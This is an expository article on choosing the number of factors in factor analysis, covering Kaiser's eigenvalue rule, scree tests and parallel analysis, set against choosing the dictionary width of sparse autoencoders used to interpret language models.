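# Choosing the number of factors in factor analysis and the width of a sparse autoencoder

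## Two models that need their size fixed in advance

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among a set of measured variables through a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. Psychologists have used it since the early twentieth century to study intelligence and personality. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a much newer tool. It is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret.

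The user must choose the number of factors in factor analysis, or the width of a sparse autoencoder (the number of entries in its dictionary), before fitting the model. Fitting does not determine either number, which leaves open whether the choice can be made from the data alone or has to depend on the user's purpose.

### The common factor model

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren's grades in different subjects all correlated, and he proposed that every grade depended on one "general intelligence" plus something particular to the subject. Larger batteries of tests did not fit a single factor, and L. L. Thurstone extended the model to several. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Factor Analysis* (2010), a set of lecture notes, Thurstone's version is still basically the one in use. Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Optimal Number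 of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, write it as

x = Λξ + δ

Here x lists one person's scores on p measured variables, and ξ lists the same person's unobserved scores on m factors. Λ is a table with p rows and m columns. Its entries are the loadings, the weights with which each factor enters each variable. The last term, δ, holds the unique part of each variable: measurement error, together with any real influence that touches that variable and no other. The model assumes that the unique parts correlate neither with one another nor with the factors. The factors therefore have to account for every correlation in the data, as the same model written for covariances makes plain:

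Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Ψ

Σ is the p × p matrix of covariances among the measured variables, Φ contains the variances and covariances of the factors, and Λ′ is Λ with rows and columns exchanged. Ψ has the unique variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it adds to the variance of each variable but not to the covariance between any two variables.

*Dimension reduction through factor analysis, principal components analysis and cluster analysis* (Revelle, 2025) gives an example in which six variables, each scaled to variance 1, depend on one factor with loadings from 0.9 down to 0.4. The correlation between any two variables is the product of their loadings, so it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the first pair and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for the last. The square of a loading is the share of a variable's variance that comes from the factor, and the rest is unique to that variable.

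| Variable | Factor loading | Shared variance | Unique variance | Loading on first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| V2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| V3 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| V4 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| V5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| V6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

In practice the analyst has only the correlations and must choose m before estimating the loadings from them. One common procedure starts from a guess at each variable's shared variance, extracts m factors, recomputes the shared variances from the new loadings, and repeats until the values barely change. On Revelle's matrix with m = 1, the first loading is 0.86 after one round and 0.9 after five. A different m generally leads to different shared variances and loadings. Preacher and colleagues call the choice of m "probably the most critical subjective decision in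 factor analysis".

The number of correlations among the variables limits m, the number of factors. Six variables have 15 correlations. A model of p variables with m uncorrelated factors has pm − m(m − 1)/2 free loadings, which for six variables comes to 6 with one factor, 11 with two, 15 with three and 18 with four. A one-factor model can fail because it allows only certain patterns of correlation. Spearman found that it requires r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃ for any four variables, where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second. (In the example, 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.54 × 0.56.) With three factors, there are as many free loadings as correlations, so the correlations no longer really test the model. With four, infinitely many solutions match the data equally well, and according to the Carnegie Mellon University notes, most software will not fit the model.

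### Components, eigenvalues and rotation

Principal component analysis is closely related to factor analysis, and many users treat the two as the same. It finds the weighted sum of the measured variables that has the greatest variance, then the one with the greatest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as variables. The variance of each component is an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Each standardized variable has variance 1, so the eigenvalues for p variables add up to p.

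With two variables that correlate at r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r. A correlation of 0.6 gives 1.6 and 0.4, while a correlation of zero gives 1 and 1. Revelle's six variables give 3.16, 0.82, 0.72, 0.59, 0.44 and 0.26, so the first component carries 53 percent of the total variance. If every correlation between these variables were half as large, the first eigenvalue would drop to 2.08 and the others would move up towards 1. The eigenvalues fall more steeply when the variables share more variance, which is why so many rules for choosing m begin with them.

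In principal component analysis, a component is a sum of variables, whereas in the factor model each variable is a sum of factors plus a unique part. Principal component analysis has no Ψ, so a component includes some of the variance that belongs to single variables. In the table above, the component loadings exceed the factor loadings for every variable but the first, and the gap is widest where unique variance is largest. As a result, the single component implies a correlation of 0.30 between V5 and V6, when the true figure is 0.20. The single factor reproduces all 15 correlations exactly. Component loadings also depend more on which other variables are included. In another of Revelle's examples, with two factors, adding two variables changes the component loadings of the original variables but not their factor loadings.

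This may not matter much to someone who only wants a compact summary of the data, but it matters if the aim is to find out what the variables have in common. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of whether tests of AI models measure a single ability, prefers factors to components because a component would absorb noise specific to one test along with the shared capability.

If the factors are uncorrelated with variance 1, multiplying the loading matrix Λ by any rotation matrix T leaves the implied covariances ΛTT′Λ′ + Ψ unchanged, because TT′ is the identity matrix. The data therefore can't be used to choose between rotations, so analysts pick the one that is easiest to interpret, typically one where each variable has a large loading on few factors and small loadings on the rest. Principal components can't be rotated in this way because, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) points out,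 the requirement of maximum variance fixes each of them up to its sign. Rotation doesn't change the number of factors, m, so two analysts can agree on m even if they completely disagree about what the factors mean.

### The sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, and at each layer it turns each token into a list of numbers, the activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the main vector has 768 entries. Individual entries are hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspected superposition, in which a network represents more properties, called features, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Directions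 can outnumber dimensions if they overlap, and the overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

On that hypothesis, an activation is approximately a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. An SAE is a way to learn the list. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, it has an encoder and a decoder:

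z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is an activation vector with d entries. The encoder converts it into a vector z with n entries, using the ReLU function to replace negative values with zero. The decoder multiplies each entry of z by the corresponding column of W_dec, which is a direction in activation space, and adds the results to give x̂, an approximation of x. A latent is one of these directions together with its activation on each input, and the width n is the number of latents. The researcher still has to establish whether any given latent matches a feature of the network.

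Training adjusts the weights and the bias terms b to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations, and the researcher sets λ to decide how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The researcher's actual goal is a low L0, the average number of latents active on one input, but a count of nonzero entries provides no gradient for training, so the L1 penalty is used instead.

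Training could shrink the penalty by scaling the activations down and the decoder's directions up, without making the activations any sparser. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues hold the directions at unit length. Even then, the penalty pushes every active latent towards zero, so the reported activations are systematically too small, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes.

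The TopK variant of Gao and colleagues drops the penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. The encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, so the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k, instead of searching for a λ that produces the desired L0.

An SAE thus has two sizes to set, n and L0, and published choices of both vary widely. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a default width of four times the activation dimension with k = 64. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests every combination of widths of 4, 8 and 16 times the dimension with L0 of about 32, 64 and 128. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, 2026) uses widths from 2 to 85 times the dimension in experiments on four language models. Bricken and colleagues went up to 256 times, with 131,072 latents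 for a layer of 512 neurons.

An SAE can also have fewer working latents than its nominal width, because some latents stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents died this way when they took no countermeasures. When they did, 7 percent died in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents.

### Fewer than the variables, or many more

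*An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio et al., 2026) defines a factor model as having no more factors than variables, and a useful model has far fewer. Some methodologists hold that the true number of influences exceeds the number of variables, but no analyst could fit a model of that size. An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation vector has entries. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives this as the reason for using SAEs, since principal component analysis and factor analysis return at most one direction per dimension, which is too few if the network represents more features than that.

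A factor model fails if it has more unknowns than measurements. An SAE avoids this problem through sparsity. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained SAEs on the 768-entry vectors of GPT-2 Small with widths from 768 to 98,304, and at every width only about 35 to 44 latents were active on an average input. The widest SAE had 128 times as many latents as the vector has entries, but it described each activation with far fewer directions than there are dimensions. If L0 were allowed to approach d, reconstruction would become trivial. An SAE's economy therefore comes from a small L0, rather than from a small number of latents as in factor analysis, so n has no ceiling like the one that counting puts on m. Shi and colleagues stress that the researcher chooses n, which is distinct from the unknown number of features in the network.

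The SAE also has no counterpart to Ψ. It is trained to reconstruct the whole activation, including variation specific to a single entry, and it computes its latents directly from the data, whereas factor scores can only be estimated. In both respects a latent is more like a principal component than a factor, and any analogy between m and n has to account for these differences.

A wrong number also causes different problems in the two models. An analyst who keeps too few factors forces variables with different causes onto the same factor, and may end up naming a cause that does not exist. Keeping too many means estimating more loadings from the same data, which makes the estimates less precise, and the extra factors may not appear in the next sample. Preacher and MacCallum, in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, warn of "drastic consequences" for what the results mean.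 Hatua and colleagues worry that an SAE dictionary that is too small may merge unrelated concepts into one latent, while one that is too large may waste capacity or leave many latents underused. A wide dictionary may also replace a broad latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting, so someone looking for a single concept finds it spread across several latents. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one latent active per input. It could rebuild every activation perfectly by having a latent for every point in the space, but its user would learn nothing about the network.

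## The eigenvalue-greater-than-one rule and the scree plot

The most common way of choosing m in factor analysis is to count the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix that exceed 1. Wilson and Cooper (2008), in *Finding the magic number*, cite a review of two years of psychology literature that found 1,700 studies using some form of exploratory factor analysis, most of which relied on this rule. They suspect this is because SPSS, a popular statistics package, offered only this rule and the scree plot. A scree plot is a graph of the eigenvalues in descending order, from which the analyst judges the number of factors by eye. Both methods use only the eigenvalues, so small examples worked by hand are enough to show where they go wrong.

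### Guttman's bound and Kaiser's reasons

The rule grew out of a theorem in *Some Necessary Conditions for Common-Factor Analysis* (Guttman, 1954). Guttman proved that reproducing a correlation matrix exactly requires at least as many factors as the matrix has eigenvalues of 1 or more.

The argument is short for eigenvalues strictly above 1. If the standardized variables are added with weights whose squares sum to 1, part of the sum's variance comes from the factors and part from the unique variances in Ψ. The unique part is a weighted average of numbers that can't exceed 1, so it can't exceed 1 either. With p variables and m factors, there are p − m mutually perpendicular sets of weights for which the factors cancel out. Any combination of these sets, scaled so that its squared weights also sum to 1, gives a variance of at most 1. The correlation matrix can therefore have at most m eigenvalues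 above 1.

Three eigenvalues above 1 therefore mean that a model needs at least three factors, though it could have five. In the same paper, Guttman proved two better lower bounds and showed that in many cases the number of factors required is very large compared with the number of variables.

Henry Kaiser turned the bound into a rule for when to stop. His main reason, which he gave in a talk in 1959 and in print in 1960, was about reliability. A standard formula called KR-20 estimates how reliable a total score is from the agreement among its parts. For a component with eigenvalue λ it gives

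reliability = p/(p − 1) × (1 − 1/λ)

This is positive only if λ is greater than 1, so Kaiser saw no point in keeping a component with a smaller eigenvalue. Horn (1965), in *A Rationale and Test for the Number of Factors in Factor Analysis*, also reports K. W. Dickman's argument that a factor is supposed to be a broad dimension, so it would be odd for it to have less variance than a single variable. If we accept these arguments, Guttman's lower bound is also an upper bound, and the number of factors equals the number of eigenvalues above 1.

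Neither argument is strong. KR-20 treats everything that a variable does not share with the others as error, although some of it may be real. The psychologist Norman Cliff proposed using the reliabilities of the variables themselves instead. If each of six variables has a reliability of 0.8, a component with an eigenvalue of 0.8 has a reliability of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, while KR-20 gives −0.3. Kaiser replied, in *On Cliff's Formula, the Kaiser-Guttman Rule, and the Number of Factors*, that Cliff's formula would be absurd as a rule for choosing m, because with perfectly measured variables every component is perfectly reliable, however small. This is true, but it is a reason not to choose m by reliability at all, and Kaiser's argument for the number 1 depends on reliability. *On Reliability and Number of Principal Components* (1992) rejected both the reliability approach and Kaiser's rule. Against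 Dickman's argument, Wilson and Cooper point out that an eigenvalue of 1 is 10 percent of the total variance with ten variables but only 5 percent with twenty, so the share of variance a factor needs to pass falls as the analyst adds variables.

### Two factors that the rule counts as one

Suppose six variables form two groups of three. Variables in the same group correlate at 0.5, and variables in different groups correlate at b. The first principal component weights all six equally, and its eigenvalue is the sum of any row of the correlation matrix, 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 3b = 2 + 3b. The second component gives the two groups equal weights of opposite sign and has an eigenvalue of 2 − 3b. The remaining four components only contrast variables within a group, and each has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

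If b is 0.2, the eigenvalues are 2.6, 1.4 and four of 0.5, and the rule keeps two factors. If b is 0.4, the eigenvalues are 3.2, 0.8 and four of 0.5, and the rule keeps one. The rule drops the second factor whenever b is above one third. But the second case still has two groups, and one factor can't explain the correlations. If we take two variables from each group, Spearman's condition for a single factor fails, because the product of the two within-group correlations is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the product of two between-group correlations is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A model with two factors fits both cases exactly, with loadings of about 0.71 and a correlation between the factors of 0.4 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

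These are population values, with no sampling error, and Guttman's theorem holds in both cases. In the second case, its lower bound is one factor and the actual number is two. It is a mistake to treat the lower bound as the number of factors.

The result also depends on how many variables the analyst measured. With b at 0.4 and k variables in each group, the second eigenvalue is 0.5 + 0.1k, so for the same two factors the rule gives a count of one when each has three variables and two when each has six. Browne (1967), in *A Note on Lower Bounds for the Number of Common Factors*, proved more generally that Guttman's bounds can't decrease as variables are added.

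Some analysts make the rule's errors worse by applying the cutoff to the reduced correlation matrix, which has the shared variances on its diagonal instead of ones. Preacher and MacCallum list this as a common misuse. In the example, the shared variances are all 0.5, so every eigenvalue drops by 0.5. When b = 0.2, the two largest eigenvalues are then 2.1 and 0.9, so the rule keeps only one factor in that case too.

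The Tom Swift in Preacher and MacCallum's title is a fictional analyst from a 1967 article by J. Scott Armstrong. He takes 11 measurements of 63 metal boxes, and all 11 depend on five properties: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. The rule keeps three components, one of which mixes density with cost. Armstrong blamed factor analysis in general, but Preacher and MacCallum trace the failure to his choices. Thickness, width and length were correlated, only two measurements reflected density well, and only one reflected cost well. Several measurements, such as volume, were also products of others, which the factor model does not allow for. These products make the example less clean than the six variables above, but both examples have correlated factors and few variables per factor.

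### Unrelated variables with large eigenvalues

The rule can also keep too many factors because analysts must apply it to samples. Guttman assumed, in words that Horn quotes, "that population parameters are used, and not sample statistics".

Two variables that are unrelated in the population will still correlate slightly by chance in a sample. If the correlation is 0.1 or −0.1, the eigenvalues are 1.1 and 0.9, and the rule keeps a component that reflects only chance. With more variables, the eigenvalues still average 1, so some exceed 1 unless all of them equal it exactly. The first components have the greatest variance in the sample, so they pick up any chance correlations.

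Random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of matrices filled with random numbers, shows how large the effect is. Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An empirical Kaiser criterion*, use a result by Marčenko and Pastur for p unrelated variables measured on N people. When both numbers are large, the sample eigenvalues fall between

(1 − √(p/N))² and (1 + √(p/N))²

With 30 variables and 100 people, these limits are about 0.2 and 2.4. Even if the data are pure noise, the first component should have more than twice the variance of a single variable, and the rule would keep close to half of the 30 components. The formula is an approximation for large matrices, but it works well at ordinary sizes. Horn generated random numbers for 65 variables and 297 people and got a largest eigenvalue of 2.10, where the formula gives 2.15. Twenty-nine of his 65 eigenvalues were above 1.

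With a sample of 1,000 people, the upper limit for 30 variables falls to 1.38, but about half of the eigenvalues still lie above 1. A larger sample helps more when real factors are present. The factors take up part of the total variance, so the other eigenvalues are below 1 in the population and exceed 1 in a sample only by chance. Ruengvirayudh and Brooks (2022), in *Sample Size for Parallel Analysis and Not-So-Common Criteria for Dimensions*, drew repeated samples from the national examination results of about 400,000 Thai students. For nine mathematics questions that they had selected to measure one factor, the rule kept an average of 2.8 factors in samples of 100 and 1.2 in samples of 1,000.

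Measuring the whole population would remove sampling error, but Guttman's theorem also assumes that the factor model is exactly true, and Preacher and MacCallum expect that it never is. *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* also objects that the lower bounds are strictly valid only for matrices constructed from the model, so it is unclear how relevant they are to observed data.

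Raising the cutoff makes the rule less likely to keep too many factors but more likely to miss real ones. With a cutoff of 1.4, Ruengvirayudh and Brooks got an average of 1.2 factors from the nine questions in samples of 100 and almost exactly one in samples of 200. But in the six-variable example with b = 0.25, the second eigenvalue is 1.25, so Kaiser's rule would keep the second factor and the higher cutoff would discard it. No single cutoff can deal with both problems, because the right one depends on the sample size and on how much variance the earlier factors have taken up.

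### The empirical Kaiser criterion

Braeken and van Assen therefore replace the constant with a series of reference values, one for each eigenvalue. The first is the upper limit for unrelated variables, (1 + √(p/N))². For later eigenvalues they multiply this limit by the average variance that remains after the earlier components. If l₁, l₂ and so on are the sample eigenvalues, the reference for the j-th is

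(p − l₁ − … − lⱼ₋₁)/(p − j + 1) × (1 + √(p/N))²

or 1, whichever is larger. The analyst keeps factors until an eigenvalue fails to exceed its reference.

The multiplication is needed because the limit for unrelated variables is a fair comparison only for the first eigenvalue. When the first component accounts for much of the variance, the second eigenvalue has to be small, even if it reflects a real factor. The table shows the criterion applied to the six variables, treating the population eigenvalues as if they came from a sample of 100 people.

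| Position | Eigenvalue, b = 0.2 | Reference | Eigenvalue, b = 0.4 | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.55 | 3.2 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.05 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

With b = 0.2, the second factor passes only because its reference has dropped from 1.55 to 1.05. With b = 0.4, the formula gives a second reference of 0.87, which the minimum raises to 1. With 200 people the formula would give 0.77, and the eigenvalue of 0.8 would pass without the minimum. Because of the minimum, the criterion keeps one factor however large the sample. In an infinite sample all the references equal 1 and the criterion becomes Kaiser's rule again, so it corrects for sampling error but does not close the gap between Guttman's bound and the true number of factors.

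Braeken and van Assen give a practical reason for the minimum. In one of their examples, 20 variables depend on four factors that correlate at 0.6, and two pairs of variables also overlap for another reason, such as similar wording. Without the minimum, the criterion would keep 14 factors even at the population level. They also repeat Kaiser's reliability argument, which is a weaker defence for the reasons Cliff gave.

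The same example shows the benefit of lowering the reference for later eigenvalues. With 200 people, the first reference is 1.73, while the second, third and fourth population eigenvalues are only about 1.3. In a simulated sample, the criterion kept all four factors. Parallel analysis, which compares each eigenvalue with its counterpart in random data, kept one. Braeken and van Assen designed their criterion for questionnaires that measure several related traits with a few questions each.

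The theory behind the criterion covers only its first reference value. Braeken and van Assen know of no useful theory for the distribution of sample eigenvalues when real factors are present, so they set the later reference values with a reasonable adjustment, which they test by simulation.

### The scree test

The scree test, the other widely used method, has no fixed threshold. Raymond Cattell introduced it in *The Scree Test For The Number Of Factors* (1966) and named it after the rubble that collects at the foot of a cliff. The analyst plots the eigenvalues in descending order. Those of the substantive factors drop steeply, forming the cliff, and the small ones that come from error and trivial influences form the scree, a nearly straight line sloping down from its base. The analyst keeps the factors above the elbow, the point where the steep part meets the line.

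Cattell's test compares the eigenvalues with one another instead of with 1, so it can detect a factor whose eigenvalue is below 1, which Kaiser's rule would miss. In the six-variable example with b = 0.4, the second eigenvalue is 0.8 and the last four are all 0.5, so a reader who looks for the start of the flat part will count two factors.

Eigenvalues that are equal in the population form a slope in a sample. Braeken and van Assen simulated samples of 100 people on eight variables with two factors, where the last six eigenvalues were all 0.36 in the population. In the samples, those six averaged 0.51, 0.43, 0.37, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.23. A second eigenvalue of 0.8 would sit only a little above such a slope and would be easy to mistake for the top of the scree. The scree test relies on a visible gap in size between the factors that matter and the ones that don't, and there is often no such gap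 when loadings are weak or factors are correlated.

Readers disagree about how many factors a scree plot shows. In *Inter-Rater Reliability of Scree Test and Mean Square Ratio Test* (1979), five people applied the scree test to 300 simulated matrices, and their agreement was very low. Streiner (1998), in *Factors Affecting Reliability of Interpretations of Scree Plots*, gave ten plots to six experienced readers and 11 novices. He measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if readers agree completely and near 0 if the differences among readers are much larger than those among plots. It was 0.33 in both groups for five artificial plots. For five plots from real data, it was no higher than 0.05 in either group, and the experienced readers did slightly worse than the novices. This suggests that experience didn't help much. It doesn't prove that the readers were guessing, because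 five plots are few and an intraclass correlation can also be low when the plots all suggest similar numbers of factors.

Part of the problem with the scree plot is that its slopes depend on how it is drawn. A taller vertical axis makes every drop look steeper, and Streiner points out that programs vary the ratio of the two axes. In one published attempt at stricter rules, Keith Zoski and Stephen Jurs require the scree to slope at no more than 40 degrees from the horizontal, but that angle changes with the shape of the graph.

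### Reading the elbow by formula

A formula removes the disagreement between readers, but someone first has to decide what an elbow is. Raîche, Walls and colleagues, in *Non-Graphical Solutions for Cattell's Scree Test*, offer two definitions. The first, the optimal coordinates method, looks for the straight part of the plot. For each eigenvalue it draws a line from the last eigenvalue through the next one down and extends the line backwards. An eigenvalue on or above this extension counts as part of the cliff, as long as it is also at least 1 or larger than random data would produce. The second definition, the acceleration factor, looks for the sharpest bend. It calculates

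lⱼ₊₁ − 2lⱼ + lⱼ₋₁

at each position j, places the elbow where the result is largest, and keeps the factors before it, subject to the same minimum.

In the six-variable example, both methods keep two factors when b = 0.2. When b = 0.4, they differ only without the minimum eigenvalue of 1. The line through the four eigenvalues of 0.5 is flat, so the optimal coordinates method places 0.8 above the scree and would keep the second factor if there were no minimum. The acceleration factor is 2.1 at the second position and 0.3 at the third, so that method puts the elbow at the second position and keeps one factor, with or without the minimum. The large drop from 3.2 to 0.8 hides the smaller drop from 0.8 to 0.5. Two careful readers could disagree about this plot for the same reason.

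Older numerical versions of the scree test fit regression lines to different stretches of the plot and compare their slopes. In the simulations by Raîche and colleagues, two of these had smaller average errors than the new methods, but neither can be used when there are only one or two factors, so an analyst would have to rule out those numbers first.

### The case for a trained reader

The scree test has a fairly good record, even though readers often disagree about where to cut the plot. Preacher and MacCallum cite several studies in which it gave the right number of factors most of the time. According to Raîche and colleagues, work by Wayne Velicer and others found that it tends to keep too many factors, but seldom more than two too many. Readers who miss by one in different directions can disagree often and still be close to the right number.

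How accurately people read scree plots depends on how clear the plots are. In *Determining The Correct Number Of Components To Extract*, Kanyongo (2005) had two graduate students with some experience read 360 simulated plots. With three components, and eight variables loading at 0.8 on each, they were right at least 87 percent of the time. The break in these plots is clear because three of the population eigenvalues are 5.48 and the other 21 are 0.36. With six components, and four variables loading at only 0.5 on each, the eigenvalues are 1.75 and 0.75, and Kanyongo thinks even an experienced reader could not say where such a plot breaks. He considers low to moderate loadings typical of real data and recommends against using the scree plot on its own.

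Kaiser's later defence of his rule also relied on trained judgement. He wrote that the rule often gives the "right" result, meaning the number of factors that "factor-analytic grandmasters" would choose. When it fails, he wrote, it is about as likely to keep too many factors as too few. But if experts' judgement is the standard, an analyst who has it can use it directly. Preacher and MacCallum recommend examining the scree plot together with a parallel analysis, considering what is known about the variables. They advise an analyst who gets conflicting results to rotate solutions with several numbers of factors and choose the one that makes the most sense.

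## Parallel analysis and other comparisons with simulated data

In the 1965 paper that reported the eigenvalues of 65 random variables, Horn proposed using such eigenvalues in place of Kaiser's cutoff of 1. If random data of the same size give a first eigenvalue of 2.10, the first eigenvalue of the real data would have to exceed 2.10 to count as evidence of a factor. Later authors named the method parallel analysis. According to a 2016 commentary in Psychometrika, Horn thought of it as a temporary fix until others developed more formal procedures. They soon did, but in *Validierung und Weiterentwicklung neuer Methoden zur Bestimmung der Faktorenzahl in explorativen Faktorenanalysen* (2022), Brandenburg still calls parallel analysis the gold standard for judging new methods.

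### Horn's procedure and its variants

For p variables measured on N people, the analyst takes four steps:

1. Fill a table of N rows and p columns with independent, normally distributed random numbers.
2. Compute the correlation matrix of the columns and sort its eigenvalues in descending order.
3. Repeat this many times, then average the first eigenvalues, the second eigenvalues and so on.
4. Go down the list of observed eigenvalues and keep factors until one fails to exceed the average at the same position.

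The random data serve as a null baseline, showing what the same analysis yields when there is nothing to find. Horn's example used 65 measures of ability. According to McArdle (2016), Kaiser's rule kept 16 factors and Horn's procedure kept nine.

The average is a lenient threshold for the first factor. If the variables are unrelated, the first observed eigenvalue is another random draw and exceeds the average nearly half the time. In 1995 L. W. Glorfeld proposed using the 95th percentile of the simulated eigenvalues, which reduces the chance of exceeding the threshold to 5 percent. The choice of threshold can matter in practice. *Development of the awareness, skills, knowledge*, which presents a questionnaire on cultural competence, compares 204 people's answers to 84 questions with 1,000 random data sets.

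| Position | Observed eigenvalue | Random data, average | Random data, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.51 | 2.58 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 2.91 | 2.28 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 2.22 | 2.21 | 2.27 |
| 6 | 2.15 | 2.14 | 2.20 |
| 7 | 1.88 | 2.08 | 2.14 |

The questionnaire's developers used the 95th percentile and kept four factors. The average would have kept six, although the sixth passes by only 0.003.

Studies have not shown the stricter threshold to be clearly better. *Risky Business* cites a test of Glorfeld's proposal that gave it no clear support, and Caron (2025), in *A Comparison of the Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test to Other Stopping Rules*, cites two simulation studies in which the average did better. Achim (2017), in *Testing the number of required dimensions in exploratory factor analysis*, suggests why. He traces the belief that parallel analysis keeps too many factors to simulations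 that included variables unrelated to any factor. In his own simulations, every variable depended on a factor, and using the average kept too many factors in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases.

Andreas Buja and Nermin Eyuboglu introduced a permutation version in 1992. The analyst shuffles each column of the real data separately instead of drawing random numbers. Each variable keeps its distribution, however skewed, but the values in a row no longer come from the same person, so only chance correlations remain. Analysts commonly shuffle the data 19 times and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the corresponding eigenvalue from every shuffle. If the variables are unrelated, the real first eigenvalue is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, so it is the largest 5 percent of the time.

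The random-number and permutation versions usually give similar results with correlation matrices but can differ widely with covariance matrices, because shuffling preserves each variable's variance, while standard random numbers have a variance of 1. Saccenti and Timmerman (2017), in *Considering Horn's parallel analysis from a random matrix theory point of view*, applied both versions to the covariances of ratings of 14 emotions by people in 48 nations. Depending on the nation, the random-number version kept 9 to 14 components, while the permutation version kept 0 to 4. Most of the ratings had variances well above 1, so almost any component looked large compared with those from the random numbers.

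Analysts also disagree about whether to use the full correlation matrix, which has ones on its diagonal, or the reduced matrix, which has estimates of the shared variances on its diagonal. Principal component analysis uses the full matrix, so using that matrix to count factors is inconsistent. Unlike Kaiser's rule, parallel analysis works with either matrix, as long as the analyst treats the real and random data alike. In random data the variables share almost no variance, so the eigenvalues of the reduced matrix lie around 0 instead of 1.

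As a result, parallel analysis can keep very small factors. In *Development and preliminary psychometric evaluation of a modified Chinese instrument*, a study of a questionnaire on exercise for people with diabetes, the first four eigenvalues of the reduced matrix were 10.78, 0.59, 0.41 and 0.16, and the corresponding 95th percentiles in random data were 0.57, 0.35, 0.29 and 0.24. Parallel analysis therefore kept three factors, although the first eigenvalue was 18 times the second.

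### Why the comparison is exact only for the first factor

Random data show how large the first eigenvalue gets when there are no factors, which is the right comparison for deciding whether there are any. Saccenti and Timmerman show that, for covariance matrices, this step is equivalent to a formal test based on the Tracy-Widom distribution, the theoretical distribution of the largest eigenvalue of a large random matrix. Once the analyst has accepted one factor, the right comparison for the second eigenvalue is data with exactly one factor. Green, Xu and Thompson, in *Relative Accuracy of Two Modified Parallel Analysis Methods*, say that data with no factors give the wrong reference distribution at this stage.

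With correlation matrices, the mistake usually leads to too few factors, because the eigenvalues must add up to p. In the earlier example of six variables in two groups, with correlations of 0.4 between groups, the first eigenvalue is 3.2. The other five add up to 2.8, an average of 0.56, while the eigenvalues of random data average 1. The second factor's eigenvalue of 0.8 is well above 0.56, but the second of six random eigenvalues averages more than 1 at any sample size, so parallel analysis misses the factor however many people the analyst measures.

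Parallel analysis does better here with the reduced matrix. The usual first estimate of each variable's shared variance is how well the other five predict it, which here is 0.37. Using this estimate lowers every eigenvalue by 0.63, and the second becomes 0.17. In random data the corresponding eigenvalue approaches 0 as the sample grows, so parallel analysis will detect the second factor if the sample is large enough.

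Saccenti and Timmerman report a real example of what looks like the same problem, although they used covariances. A questionnaire on the social participation of pupils with special needs has 24 questions in four groups. A model with one general factor and four specific ones fits the answers for 590 pupils adequately. Parallel analysis kept three factors when the comparison data were random numbers and two when they were permuted answers.

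In the questionnaire on cultural competence, the first eigenvalue is 24.51, so the other 83 eigenvalues average 0.72. The empirical Kaiser criterion, which lowers its reference values to account for the variance taken up by earlier factors, would keep at least ten factors, whereas parallel analysis kept four or six. The true number is unknown, but this adjustment changes the estimate by at least four factors.

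Parallel analysis can also keep too many components when the analyst uses covariances, whose eigenvalues have no fixed sum. Saccenti and Timmerman simulated 300 variables for 300 people, with noise of variance 1 and one strong component. The strong component has the largest eigenvalue, so the largest noise eigenvalue comes second. Parallel analysis therefore compares it with the second-largest eigenvalue of random data, which is smaller than the largest. At a nominal error rate of 5 percent, parallel analysis kept a nonexistent second component in up to about half of the samples. With three strong components, it kept a nonexistent fourth in up to 100 percent of samples.

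### Large samples and minor factors

As the sample grows, the random eigenvalues get closer together. For 30 variables and 100,000 people, their upper limit is only 1.03. With the full correlation matrix, the thresholds all approach 1, and parallel analysis becomes equivalent to Kaiser's rule. With the reduced matrix, the thresholds approach 0, so parallel analysis retains any factor with a positive eigenvalue.

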